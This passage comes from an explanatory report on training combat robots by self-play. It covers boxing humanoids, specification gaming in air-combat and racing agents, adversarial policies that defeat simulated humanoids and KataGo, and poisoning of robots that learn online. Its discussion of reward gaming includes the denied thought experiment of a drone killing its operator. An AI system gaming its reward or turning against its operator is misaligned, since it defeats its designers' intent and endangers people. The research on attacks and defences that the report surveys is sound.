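The learned policy conceded 9% fewer points than the script, a modest lead over a rule that can be stated in one sentence. The two differed more in how quickly people improved against them. Four of the ten people described the script as repetitive or predictable, and they improved about twice as fast against it as against the learned policy. But they did improve against both, and because the learned policy is frozen, its lead over a human who keeps playing should shrink.

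The study shows that a policy trained only against a copy can give a live person a hard game, though under restricted conditions. The human's bat carried a tracker that reported its position to the robot, and the team limited the robot's arm commands to prevent injury. Nobody has published a comparable controlled study in which a humanoid that learned to box fights people.

### Who controls the robots in public boxing matches

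In the best-known public match, a G1 boxed Sergi Galiano of the entertainment outlet Supercar Blondie during his visit to Unitree. eWeek's *Chinese Humanoid Robot Wins Boxing Match Against Human* (2026) reports that the robot landed several body shots and then knocked him off balance onto the mat. The match is limited evidence of how well the robot can fight a person, because eWeek calls the session "staged" and does not identify who or what controlled the robot.

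A person was most likely steering the robot that beat Galiano, but this is an inference from the date of the match, since who or what controlled the robot does not appear to be public knowledge. *A Unitree robot had a boxing match with a human* (Reid, 2026) described the match in March 2026. But its publisher, Supercar Blondie, was already offering a video of Galiano boxing a G1 in June 2025, in *We went all the way to China for an exclusive look* (Hershman-Jones, 2025). If that is the same match, it took place at about the time of Unitree's first robot tournament, in late May 2025. Human operators controlled the four G1s in that tournament remotely, according to Yicai's *China's Unitree Hosts World's First Android Boxing Contest*. Popular Science's *In world's first humanoid boxing match, gloating robot face plants* (2025) adds that the robots also performed some pre-programmed actions.

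A remote-controlled robot can still use learned movements. At ringside in 2025, operators gave commands by remote and by voice while AI-based software controlled the robots' motion, according to OODA Loop. The division was similar at the World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2026. One winning team's robot had learned its punches and turns from motion-capture data, according to Global Times' *Real-world humanoid skills tested freestyle fighting at 2nd WHRG* (2026), while Peking University's robot had an operator who also boxes.

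An exhibition can also favour the human. At the CES trade fair in Las Vegas in January 2026, visitors fought G1s at Unitree's stand, and a Sky News reporter kicked one into the ropes. Mondo's *Potukli se ljudi i roboti* (2026) gives the reporter's view that the robot had no chance of landing a blow, partly because Unitree wanted visitors to enjoy themselves.

Unitree made a stronger claim on 7 September 2026, when it released a video of a G1 sparring with a person and said that the robot fought with no remote control or outside intervention, as Exame's *Robô humanoide da Unitree 'vê o futuro' e luta boxe* (2026) reports. The company credits a world model, a network that predicts how the scene and the opponent will move next so that the robot can plan ahead. It has released few technical details. Xataka's *Unitree ya tiene el primer robot humanoide* cautions that the evidence is a company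 demonstration and that such videos often contain more marketing than reality. VTC News' *'Võ sĩ' robot đầu tiên trên thế giới có thể chiến đấu* points to on-screen logs suggesting that the model ran on an external computer. That would be consistent with Unitree's claim, since no human would be operating the robot, but the robot would depend on a data link.

In November, Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, said that two robots had also fought each other autonomously and could perform between a dozen and about 20 actions, according to Global Times' *Unitree founder explains why robot fighting is less entertaining than before* (2026). His claim is plausible, given what RoboStriker's robots did under motion capture, but no independent test has confirmed it, and it is unclear whether Unitree's model learned by self-play.

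### Why copies replace people in training

One obstacle to training against people is the risk of injury. In December 2025, a Unitree G1 that was copying human movements kicked an engineer, who sank to the ground in pain, according to reports collected in OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025). Liu Yiliang of the Peking University team told Global Times that safety is the bigger obstacle to bouts between robots and people, because a robot's rigid parts hit harder than a human body of similar weight. Unitree advises onlookers to stay two to three metres away from the H2-X, a newer humanoid, according to Free Press Journal's *'Please Use The Robot Safely & In A Friendly Manner'*, but a sparring partner has to come closer. The danger would also be greatest early in training, when the robot's movements are close to random.

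Even if a robot were perfectly safe to fight, people could not give it enough practice. Based on the settings that Rho and colleagues list, their boxer trained for about 85,000 hours of simulated fighting, or nearly ten years without a break. In the two fencing studies, people played less than three hours of games in total. A sparring partner who boxed eight hours a day, every day, would need 29 years to provide as much practice as the simulation, and would have to start again whenever the designers changed the reward.

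A copy of the learner is always available and always about as good as the learner, but it also has the same body. Every opponent in RoboStriker's training was another G1, 1.3 metres tall, with the same reach and joints. An adult is taller, usually at least twice as heavy, and can grab an arm or pick up a chair. Self-play between two G1s that can only box would never produce the somersaults and cardboard boxes that soldiers have used to fool AI systems.

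The mathematical guarantee has the same limit. At an exact equilibrium of a zero-sum game, no opponent, even one the policy has never met, can push the policy's average result below a known value. Yin and colleagues argue that their training approaches such an equilibrium, provided that each update comes close to a best response. But their analysis assumes that both fighters make only movements the decoder can produce. A person can move in other ways, so the guarantee does not cover fights against people. Even when both fighters keep to those movements, the guarantee is only approximate, and an opponent trained to find the policy's remaining weaknesses may succeed, as later experiments on humanoids show.

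The simulated copies that replace people in training feel no pain and cannot surrender, so none of the boxing rewards described here penalizes injuring someone or gives the robot a reason to stop when the opponent gives up. Rho and colleagues reward damage directly, which is harmless between two simulated robots. In a real fight, both sides may want to spare a bystander or accept a surrender, but a strictly zero-sum score cannot represent an outcome that is better for both.

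## Why competitive training produces strategies nobody planned

Reinforcement learning strengthens any behaviour that raises the reward, including behaviour the designer never imagined. Competition makes surprises more likely because each successful tactic pushes the opponent to learn a counter, which changes the problem the first robot has to solve. Some fights have no best tactic, so training can cycle through the same tactics without settling on one. Unplanned strategies can also arise because the reward leaves out something the designer cares about, or because the simulator has flaws that the robot learns to exploit.

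### A fight with no best move

Suppose two robots fight in short exchanges, and each picks one of three moves. A jab beats a grab, a grab beats a guard, and a guard beats a jab. The winner of an exchange gets 1 point and the loser gets −1. If both robots pick the same move, neither scores.

If each robot trains only against the other's latest habit, they cycle through the same strategies, like the attacker and defender in the earlier punching example. The best reply to jabbing is to guard, the best reply to guarding is to grab, and the best reply to grabbing is to jab. Every update beats the policy it trained against, so the scores look like progress, but after three updates the latest strategy is jabbing again. A designer who stops training at an arbitrary moment gets a robot with one habit and an obvious weakness.

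Here too, a robot can escape the cycle by choosing at random. Against such a robot, the average score of each reply is

jab: P(grab) − P(guard)

grab: P(guard) − P(jab)

guard: P(jab) − P(grab)

where P(grab) is the probability that the robot grabs, and so on. These three scores always add up to zero. Unless all of them are zero, at least one is positive, and an opponent who finds that reply will win on average. For example, if the robot jabs half the time and splits the rest equally, an opponent who always guards averages 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 points per exchange. All three scores are zero only when the robot uses each move a third of the time. Nobody can beat that equal mix in the long run. It doesn't win either, though, because it averages zero even against a robot that does nothing but jab.

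Cycles of this kind appear to occur in humanoid boxing. In their August 2026 paper, Yin and colleagues report that a simulated boxer trained only against its opponent's latest version cycled and lost skills it had learned earlier. It spent 58% of its time within striking distance and facing its opponent, compared with 82% for a boxer trained with the full RoboStriker method, which also trains against an average of past behaviour. The lower figure alone does not prove cycling, since a robot can hang back for other reasons, but Yin and colleagues also describe severe oscillations during training.

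### A reward that leaves something out

We can add a fourth move, ramming, which beats the other three but wrecks both machines. If both robots ram, the exchange is a draw. The table gives one robot's score for each combination of moves, with ramming scored in two ways.

| Robot's move | Against jab | Against grab | Against guard | Against ram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jab | 0 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Grab | −1 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
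| Guard | +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Ram, damage ignored | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Ram, damage costs 2 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

If the reward ignores damage, no other move ever scores higher than ramming, and self-play should end with both robots ramming every time. Each robot then averages 0 points, the same as with the equal mix, so someone looking only at the scores could not tell that every exchange now destroys two robots.

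If ramming carries a 2-point penalty, it is never worth using, because the equal mix scores one point more whichever move the opponent makes. If the penalty is only 0.5 points, ramming scores half a point more than the equal mix against every move. Two learners could then settle into ramming each other and losing half a point each time, because a robot that stopped alone would lose a full point. To prevent this outcome here, the designer has to anticipate ramming and set the penalty above 1 point, the score for a win.

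Ramming when damage carries no penalty is an example of specification gaming, which means earning high reward in a way the designer did not intend. Something close to it happened in the AlphaDogfight Trials, a simulated air-combat contest run by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) in 2020. Eight companies entered AI agents that flew simulated F-16 fighters at close range. On 20 August the winning agent, from the small company Heron Systems, beat a human F-16 pilot 5–0, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020). The pilot, call sign Banger, had recently graduated from the Air Force's course for F-16 weapons instructors, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*.

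In its earlier fights against other AI agents, Heron's agent turned straight towards its opponent, fired its gun on the way in and veered off at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. The Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations* describes these attacks and adds that Banger, who had watched them, tried evasive manoeuvres but never fired a shot.

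Human pilots do not normally practise such attacks on each other. The US Air Force's *Air Operations Rules and Procedures* (2022) requires aircraft to stay at least 500 feet apart in most air-to-air training. It also requires an attacker to break off a gun attack from within 45 degrees of the target's nose once the aircraft are less than 9,000 feet apart. This edition is newer than the contest, but the Center for Public Integrity described similar limits in 2020.

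The best explanation of why an agent would learn to attack head-on comes from the runner-up, Lockheed Martin, whose engineers published their reward formulas. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide et al., 2021) describes an agent that switches between three policies. The engineers rewarded one policy for getting behind the opponent's tail, the position fighter pilots prefer. For the other two, they replaced that term with one that depended only on how directly the aircraft's nose pointed at the opponent. Those two learned to attack from all sides, including head-on. In its own match against a graduate of the instructors' course, the combined agent also won 5–0, with aggressive shots from the front and the side.

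The contest's scoring favoured such attacks too. An aircraft lost health in only two ways, by flying below 1,000 feet or by being in front of the opponent's gun. With the gun on target, the damage per second was

(3000 − d) / 2500

where d is the distance in feet, between 500 and 3,000. Closing from 2,000 feet to 1,000 doubled the damage rate from 0.4 to 0.8. The formula does not depend on the direction of the attack, and a near miss cost nothing. In a real fight, a pilot who destroys an enemy at very short range may fly into the wreckage. The simulation left that cost out, much as the first version of the ramming game ignores damage.

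It is debatable whether this was a flaw in the agents. The Air Force rules apply to training, where a collision would kill two people needlessly, and a pilot in a war might accept a head-on shot. Heron's agent also had a great advantage in aiming because it received exact information about both aircraft, which is never available in actual combat, according to Aviation Today (2020). With real sensors, a pass at 100 feet would be much riskier. The safest conclusion is that the agents learned tactics suited to the contest's rules, and that nobody had tested those tactics in real combat conditions. *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that when DARPA later moved to real aircraft, engineers had to add rules against overloading the airframe, which the simulations had lacked.

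The best-known story about a weapon that earns its reward in an unintended way describes an event that never happened. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a London conference about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying air defences. In his account, the drone killed its operator when the operator told it to spare a target, as The Irish Times' *AI controlled US military drone reportedly kills operator in test* (2023) reported.

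The Air Force denied the story. On 2 June the Royal Aeronautical Society, which had held the conference, added a notice that Hamilton admitted he "mis-spoke", according to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators*. In a statement quoted by Mezha.Media, the society called the simulation a "thought experiment" from outside the military. Hamilton said, "We've never run that experiment", but he still considered the outcome plausible.

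The thought experiment has the same logic as ramming, since the drone's score leaves out the operator's life. But reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the learner tries. For a drone to learn to attack its operator, the simulation would have to include an operator it could attack and let it keep earning points afterward. The thought experiment illustrates specification gaming but is not evidence of how any real drone behaves.

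### Countermoves and simulator flaws

A very simple reward can lead to a long series of tactics and counters. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes the classic demonstration, in which OpenAI trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulator. The players were spheres that could move, grab objects and lock them in place, in a world with walls, boxes and ramps. At each step, the hiders got 1 point if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers got the opposite. For the first 40% of each game, the seekers could not move and nobody scored. Players lost points for straying too far from the play area, but the reward did not directly include points for using boxes or ramps.

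| Games played, approximately | New behaviour |
|---|---|
| From the start | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| 25 million | Hiders build shelters out of boxes and lock them in place |
| 100 million | Seekers use ramps to jump into the shelters |
| 110 million | Hiders move the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them |
| 380 million | Seekers ride on top of boxes to reach the shelters |
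| Later | Hiders lock all the boxes before they build |

Each tactic made the other team's old behaviour less rewarding, which pushed that team to find a new one. Baker and colleagues expected the series to end when the hiders locked the ramps, but another tactic appeared about 270 million games later. An engineer watching the players 200 million games into training could easily have concluded that no new tactics would appear. A long quiet period in training is therefore weak evidence that a fighter has settled on its final tactics.

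The hiders' reward kept falling even after they learned to lock the boxes as a counter, probably because teams of one or two hiders often lacked the time to lock them all. Fewer of the stages appeared when the simulated world varied less from game to game.

The box-riding tactic came from a flaw in the simulator. A movement command pushed a player along even when the player was not touching the ground. A seeker could therefore climb a locked ramp onto a box, grip the box and move forward, carrying the box with it. In reality, a person standing on a crate cannot move it by pulling at it. Nothing in the training process distinguished this flaw from a law of physics, because the seekers were scored on what happened in the simulator.

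A tactic that relies on a difference between the simulator and the real world, known as the sim-to-real gap, will fail on a real machine. In hide-and-seek the mistake is obvious on video, but it would be much harder to see in a fighting robot whose lunge needs slightly more grip than a real floor provides.

Pope and colleagues found that the same network, given the same inputs, produced outputs that differed by about one part in a million on different graphics processors. The agent acted 50 times a second, so the differences added up, and some became large enough to turn a win into a loss. To deal with this, the team trained the policies on rounded numbers.

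### What a human opponent adds

Human opponents expect a machine to respect conventions, some of which nobody has written down precisely. The best evidence comes from a motor racing video game, where people and machines compete at close quarters, though not in combat. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes GT Sophy, a racing agent from Sony AI. In a 2021 contest over three races, four cars driven by GT Sophy scored 104 points against 52 for four of the world's best players of the game.

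The designers had to correct the reward more than once. At first they rewarded progress around the track. The agent learned to stay behind a fast opponent and collect points for progress, because overtaking risked a collision. The designers fixed this by rewarding the agent for passing other cars.

Fair driving was harder to specify. Racing rules accept some accidental contact, and human stewards decide who was to blame, partly by how the contact affected the race. Wurman and colleagues tried to write penalties that assigned blame in a similar way. As the penalties became more precise, stewards and test drivers judged the resulting policies much too aggressive. The team finally penalized the agent for every collision, whoever was at fault, and added penalties for collisions that were probably unacceptable. When they removed parts of the collision penalty in later tests, the agent became notably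 more aggressive.

The cruder penalty probably worked better because a formula that excuses some collisions leaves the learner free to cause them. A racing car can be penalized for all contact and still win, but a boxing robot has to hit its opponent. A designer who wants it to fight fairly therefore has to distinguish fair blows from foul ones, which is difficult.

Self-play also doesn't expose an agent to some of the things people do. A human driver may brake for a difficult corner a fraction of a second earlier than GT Sophy would. An agent that has raced only against copies of itself has not learned to allow for this, so it hits the human's car from behind and gets a penalty. Wurman and colleagues therefore also trained GT Sophy against earlier agents and the game's slower built-in drivers.

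The choice of training opponents affected GT Sophy's aggression as well as its skill. The agent became too aggressive when it trained only against the built-in drivers, and less competitive when it trained against an aggressive opponent. Two robots with identical rewards could therefore behave differently towards people if they trained against different opponents.

Training against opponents who all behave the same way can also leave a robot with habits that people can exploit. If every opponent in training drives on the right of a long straight, a racing agent learns to pass only on the left, and a human can block it by driving on the left. To prevent this, the team asked a retired competitive driver to identify the situations likely to decide a race on each track, then included many variations of them in training. Identifying and varying the decisive situations is feasible for three known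 tracks but much harder for a battlefield.

People have habits too, and a learned policy can exploit them without an explicit model of the person. A pilot who has always trained under rules against head-on gun attacks has had little practice at countering one, which may have helped Heron's agent in 2020. But people can change their habits quickly. DIGIT reports that Banger shifted his tactics over the five fights and survived longer each time, while Heron's agent, a frozen policy, was not allowed to learn. Banger won none of the five, and it is unknown how he would have done after fifty.

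### Useful surprises and human-like movement

Some unplanned strategies are useful, and designers use competitive training partly because they cannot write down all the good tactics themselves. The soccer robots that learned to spin on one corner of a foot turned faster than their script allowed, and the hiders' shelters were a sensible way to hide. Many of the bad strategies are also harmless because they appear in simulation, where engineers can correct the reward or fix the simulator before they build anything.

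Designers can also suppress many surprises with a motion prior, any part of the training that favours movements like those of recorded people. The evidence for this is newer than the air-combat, hide-and-seek and racing results from 2019 to 2022. In the August 2026 version of RoboStriker, Yin and colleagues removed the style reward, the term that rewards the simulated boxer for moving like the recorded boxers. The simulated boxer still advanced aggressively, but its strikes became erratic, and it abandoned a normal guard for physically unnatural postures.

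The robot fought less effectively in those postures than in the human-like style. It landed 49% of its punches against the same opponent, about 20 percentage points fewer than with the style reward. In robots that controlled their joints directly, adding the style reward doubled the share of punches landed.

This is good evidence that a motion prior can improve a boxing robot, but weaker evidence about how often strange behaviour occurs, because Yin and colleagues judged the postures from images of the simulation and did not count them. The robot without the style reward still used the decoder that had learned its movements from real boxers, so limiting a robot to a space of human-like movements was not enough to keep its posture natural.

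The style reward only partly restrains the robot. In the last stage of training it has a weight of 0.2, against 0.8 for the reward for fighting well, so an unnatural movement can still increase the total reward if it lands enough hits. The style reward also depends only on how the robot moves, so a textbook punch thrown at the referee would score as well for style as the same punch thrown at the opponent.

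## How opponents exploit a learned fighter

Training prepares a fighter for the opponents it trains against, so an enemy can study the finished fighter and look for situations that training never covered. The enemy can do this systematically by training an adversarial policy, an opponent whose only purpose is to make one particular policy fail. This opponent doesn't have to fight well in general, and it may lose to others that the target beats easily.

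### Training against a frozen policy

In self-play both fighters keep changing, but freezing one of them gives the other an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The next moment of a fight depends on both fighters:

s_next = T(s, a, b)

Here s is the current situation, a is the attacker's action, b is the robot's action and T stands for the physics, including any chance effects. A frozen robot picks b with its policy, so b = π_θ(o), and its observation o follows from the situation. Substituting this gives

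s_next = T(s, a, π_θ(o))

Only the attacker can now choose freely how to act. The robot's reactions have become a fixed part of the attacker's environment, and the attacker can learn by trial and error how to exploit them. The attacker doesn't need to know the robot's parameters θ, but does need a copy of the robot to practise on.

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained attackers against the simulated humanoids from Bansal's 2017 competition project. The humanoids had already trained by self-play for 680 to 1,360 million time steps, and the researchers stopped them from learning further. Each attacker trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as long, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. The attacker received a reward only at the end of a bout, positive for a win and negative for a loss or draw.

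In one of the games, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. A normal blocker won 47% of bouts. The attacker, playing as the blocker, won 86%. It lay contorted on the ground the whole time, and the runner fell over without being touched.

To find out why, the researchers made a blinded version of the runner. They replaced its information about the blocker's position with a fixed value and changed nothing else.

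| Blocker | Win rate against the normal runner | Win rate against the blinded runner |
|---|---|---|
| Normal blocker | 47% | 78% |
| Attacker | 86% | 1% |

When blinded, the runner did worse against a normal blocker but won 99% of its bouts against the attacker by running past it. The attacker had therefore been winning because its posture gave the runner's network inputs that led to bad motor commands, not because it got in the way.

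Blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of bouts in this game, so the attacker must have found particular postures that make this runner fail, rather than winning just by behaving strangely. Blinding the robot would not work as a defence in boxing, because a boxer has to see its opponent.

The attack worked less well in sumo, where a fighter that falls over loses at once. The attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One opponent fell over in 88% of bouts while trying to tackle it, but against two others the attacker won only 62% and 45% of bouts, less often than normal opponents did. Attackers with four-legged bodies did much worse. Gleave and colleagues think this is because a four-legged opponent gives its target fewer joint positions to observe, 15 instead of 24. But a four-legged body is also harder to topple, which may also explain the difference.

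An opponent that lay down or knelt would lose the bout under RoboStriker's rules, but a real fight has no such rule. Yin and colleagues report win rates against other methods but no test against an opponent trained specifically to beat the finished policy, so nobody can say how well it would resist one.

### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

The humanoids of 2017 were not very good, and stronger policies might not have the same weaknesses. The best test comes from Go, a board game in which players capture stones by surrounding them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by self-play, and it searches through a set number of possible continuations before each move.

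The team's first attacker tricked KataGo into ending the game too early. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, but a hand-written rule stopped it completely. The team then trained a second attacker against KataGo with that rule in place. This attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then captures it all. It won 97% of 1,000 games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. When KataGo searched ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on good home hardware, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

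KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Human amateurs beat the same attacker, so KataGo, despite its great skill on average, was still making a mistake that a beginner could avoid.

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's practice games from positions where the attack was under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning. After more training, the attacker used a slightly different ring and won 47% of games against a patched version that searched 4,096 positions per move.

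Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences by training new attackers against each.

| Defence | New attacker's win rate | Positions the defender searched per move |
|---|---|---|
| Known attacks added to training, version of December 2023 | 91% | 512 |
| Known attacks added to training, version of May 2024 | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 65,536 |
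| A different type of neural network | 78% | 65,536 |

The 91% came from a new trick that gets the program to give away two stones for nothing. The other attackers in the table all used variants of the ring. To a person these variants look alike and are about equally easy to stop, but the program that had been through nine rounds seems to have learned to stop them almost one at a time. It lost only a few per cent of games to attackers it had already faced.

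The defences did make attacks harder. One attacker won 81% of games against the nine-round program at 512 positions per move, but only 4% at 4,096. Within the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them. Tseng and colleagues conclude that stopping a known attack takes little computing, and that defending against a large enough collection of attacks might stop them all. Nobody has shown how large that collection would have to be.

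The more recent *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a similar result in a different setting, where attacks are made through agents that belong to neither side. It finds that simple retraining does not stop these attacks well. An existing defence called PATROL can work, according to the paper, when a single attacker faces a single target and the defender already knows about the attacker's agent, but an army will rarely know that much about its enemy.

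### Evidence from physical robots

The clearest attack on real hardware used false sensor readings. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (2024), Shi, Zhang and colleagues attacked a four-legged robot whose controller was used by the winning team in DARPA's Subterranean Challenge, a contest for robots in caves and tunnels. They trained an attacker in simulation to shift the robot's estimate of its tilt by up to 3 degrees and alter its movement commands. Errors of nearly that size occur in normal use. The real robot lost its balance on flat ground, and the team had to stop the experiment early to prevent damage. When they limited the error to 2 degrees, the attack failed in simulation and on the real robot.

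So a weakness found in simulation can also exist in the physical robot. But an opponent in a fight can't normally falsify a robot's tilt readings or send it commands. He can push it, but in simulation small pushes to the feet were not enough by themselves to make this robot fall.

Table tennis provides evidence about how robots fare against live opponents, though the players don't hit each other. Sony's robot Ace won seven of 13 games against elite players in April 2025 and one of seven against professionals, according to SlashGear's *Sony's AI Robot Took On Human Table Tennis Pros*. People scored mostly with fast topspin shots. This is weak evidence that they had found and exploited a weakness in its play, because their winning shots were also harder than their average ones and may simply have overpowered it.

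No published experiment appears to have shown that an opponent's posture or movement alone can make a physical humanoid fall. It is not yet known whether the attack on the simulated runner would work on a real boxing robot.

### Teaching a robot that learns online

None of these attackers could change its target's parameters. But a robot that learns online trains partly on its enemy's behaviour, so the enemy can influence the robot's parameters by choosing how to act.

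Suppose a robot guards its left side with probability p and its right side otherwise. It starts at p = 0.5, and after every punch it moves p by 0.02 towards the side the punch came from. The enemy gains 1 point for an unguarded hit and loses 1 point for a blocked punch. He punches left 20 times, which raises p to 0.9 and loses him 7.6 points on average. Then he punches right 20 times. The first of these punches earns him 0.8 points on average, but the robot relearns at the same rate, and all 20 together earn him 8.4 points. Over all 40 punches he gains only 0.8 points on average, so the tactic is barely worth using.

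The result changes if the first 20 punches are light taps that count a tenth as much. The enemy then loses only 0.76 points while teaching the robot and comes out about 7.6 points ahead. An enemy gains when he can teach the robot while little is at stake and strike when a lot is, and in a war he can often choose both moments.

The enemy can also corrupt the reward. If a robot earns points whenever an opponent goes down, enemies can teach it to hit lightly by dropping to the ground at every light touch.

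An attacker poisons a learner by corrupting what it learns from. *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites attacks that poison the reward, including attacks on learners that train jointly, and attacks that poison the training environment. These are established lines of research, but tampering directly with rewards requires more access than a person standing in front of a robot has. The attacks are therefore stronger evidence that learners can be misled than that a boxer could mislead one by feinting.

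Experiments with real robots that learn from people have mostly involved helpful people. In *Sample-efficient Reinforcement Learning in Robotic Table Tennis* (2020), a robot trained with three players from a local club who were told to cooperate. Its returns got worse when they tried new strokes or placements, but recovered to an acceptable level each time. The players could disturb the robot's learning without meaning to, but none of them tried to mislead it, so how much an opponent could disturb it on purpose is unknown.

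### The dilemma and the proposed ways out

If designers freeze a fighting robot's policy, opponents can keep exploiting any weakness they find, but if the robot continues to learn, opponents can influence what it learns. Each proposed remedy reduces one of these risks, but none has yet removed both.

**Varied opponents in training.** The most encouraging result comes from a very simple simulation. In *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lim and Soh (2022) trained robots to load two boxes onto a cart while a human figure wandered on the far side of a road that neither could cross. The figure was irrelevant to the task, but an attacker controlling it could make a robot freeze by loitering near a corner. During training, the figure had changed direction at every step and so covered little ground. When Lim and Soh trained new robots beside a figure that walked further before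 turning, the attackers no longer had any visible effect. It is unclear whether they also trained new attackers against these robots, which would be a harder test.

Shi and colleagues retrained their four-legged robot with a 5% chance of meeting the learned attack, then trained a new attacker against it. The new attacker failed, even with tilt errors of up to 5 degrees. But it could only change a few numbers within narrow limits, whereas a Go player can choose from an enormous number of positions. A human fighter's range of choices is probably closer to the Go player's.

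In the running game, retraining worked only against the old attacker, whose win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. A runner retrained against that attacker alone lost its skill against a normal blocker. One retrained against both kept most of its skill, though the normal blocker's win rate still rose from 48% to 57%. New attackers then beat both runners at least as often as before. Confusing the runner was no longer enough, so the new attackers had to trip it physically, which Gleave and colleagues count as some progress.

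The attacker used in training also has to be strong. *Keep on Going* (2025), a paper on humanoid movement, warns that an attacker trained in a zero-sum game may stop improving, which would leave the robot robust only to a weak attacker. The paper proposes rewarding the attacker separately for causing safety failures.

A robot that chooses its moves partly at random is harder to predict, and *Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis* (2024) describes a physical robot that picks its shots this way for that reason. But making the next move harder to predict doesn't help if every move the robot might choose fails when its opponent lies on the floor. The humanoids that Gleave and colleagues attacked already chose their actions partly at random and still lost.

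**Learning within limits.** The same table tennis robot shows a compromise between freezing and learning. Its strokes were frozen, and during play it adjusted only its preference for each one, based on whether the ball landed on the table. It reset these preferences to the standard ones for each new opponent. An opponent could teach such a robot to choose badly among its strokes, but couldn't change the strokes themselves or affect its games against anyone else. This design also prevents the robot from learning new strokes. It looks like the most promising compromise for a combat robot, although the researchers built it to improve play and didn't test it against deliberate deception.

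**Engineers can update a learned fighter away from the battlefield.** They can collect records, retrain a copy and release it after testing. The table tennis team went through seven such cycles in three months with more than 50 human opponents. New weaknesses kept appearing as the team fixed old ones, and performance was still rising at the end. Ace's results also improved between events. After the refinements of 2025 it beat three of four new opponents that December, and Onmanorama's *Robot 'Ace' outplays humans, defeats top table tennis players* (2026) reports Sony's statement that it beat professionals again in March 2026.

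Offline updating gives engineers a chance to notice staged behaviour in the records before it affects any robot, but it is slow, and official retesting would make it slower. Until the update arrives, every robot with the old policy has the same weakness. KataGo's history suggests that an update may not protect the robots for long. Its developer added the latest known attacks to its training in February 2024, and the version from that May lost more than half its games against a new attack.

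### An enemy who cannot practise thousands of times

All the trained attackers described here practised against their target or something very similar. An enemy in a war would first have to capture a robot or steal its software. He could then run the copy in simulation as often as he liked, and the eight hours of computing that Gleave and colleagues needed would be no obstacle. The hard part would be building a simulation close enough to the real machine.

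An opponent without a copy of the fighter could train against a substitute. In Lim and Soh's box-loading simulation, an attacker trained against one robot lowered a different robot's score by 6.05 points. The drop could exceed the 6 points a robot could earn at best because lost time also reduced the score. But the robots had the same design and training and differed only in their random starting points. The attack carried over poorly between separately built Go programs. The attacker trained on KataGo won 6.1% of games against one rival program and 3.5% against another.

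People were much better at adapting the attack to other programs. One member of the team, an expert Go player, studied the attacker's games and then used the ring trick without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot that the team had not set up, and other players have since beaten several other programs the same way. The attacker's exact moves depended on KataGo, but a person could understand the idea behind them and adapt it. A soldier who watches a video of a robot falling over might do the same, if a human body can perform the trick.

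Finding a weakness by hand is harder than having a learned attacker find it. Shi and colleagues gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to topple a simulated four-legged robot by pushing it and interfering with its steering. Only three succeeded, and the fastest took 4 seconds. A learned attacker with a similarly limited view and reaction speed toppled the robot in 1.4 seconds on average. The robot was a relatively easy target because its basic controller had not been trained against random pushes.

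Three in a hundred is reassuring if a robot meets one enemy. It is less so for a fleet of identical robots that meets many. If each encounter had a 3% chance of revealing a weakness, the chance that at least one of 50 encounters would do so is

1 − 0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 0.78

or 78%. The 3% figure is only illustrative, since soldiers would not get five undisturbed minutes and could not steer the robot. But the enemy needs to find the weakness only once, and can then use it against every copy until engineers replace the policy.

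## What learning adds to the risk of failure in battle

Weapons that do not learn have attacked the wrong targets. The best-documented cases involve Patriot, an American air-defence system that shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three aircrew. Patriot followed rules that programmers had written, so any danger in its record can arise without learning.

### The Patriot shootdowns

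On 22 March 2003 a British Tornado jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The battery's crew believed the missile was coming straight at them and fired, killing both people in the Tornado.

According to the Royal Air Force inquiry, summarised in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles covered missiles from all over the world and should have been much narrower, to match those Iraq had. One criterion was the lack of a reply to a coded radio query that identifies friendly aircraft. The Tornado's equipment for replying had a fault, probably a power failure, that its crew did not know about. The Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted query that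 all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew knew little about the other aircraft nearby.

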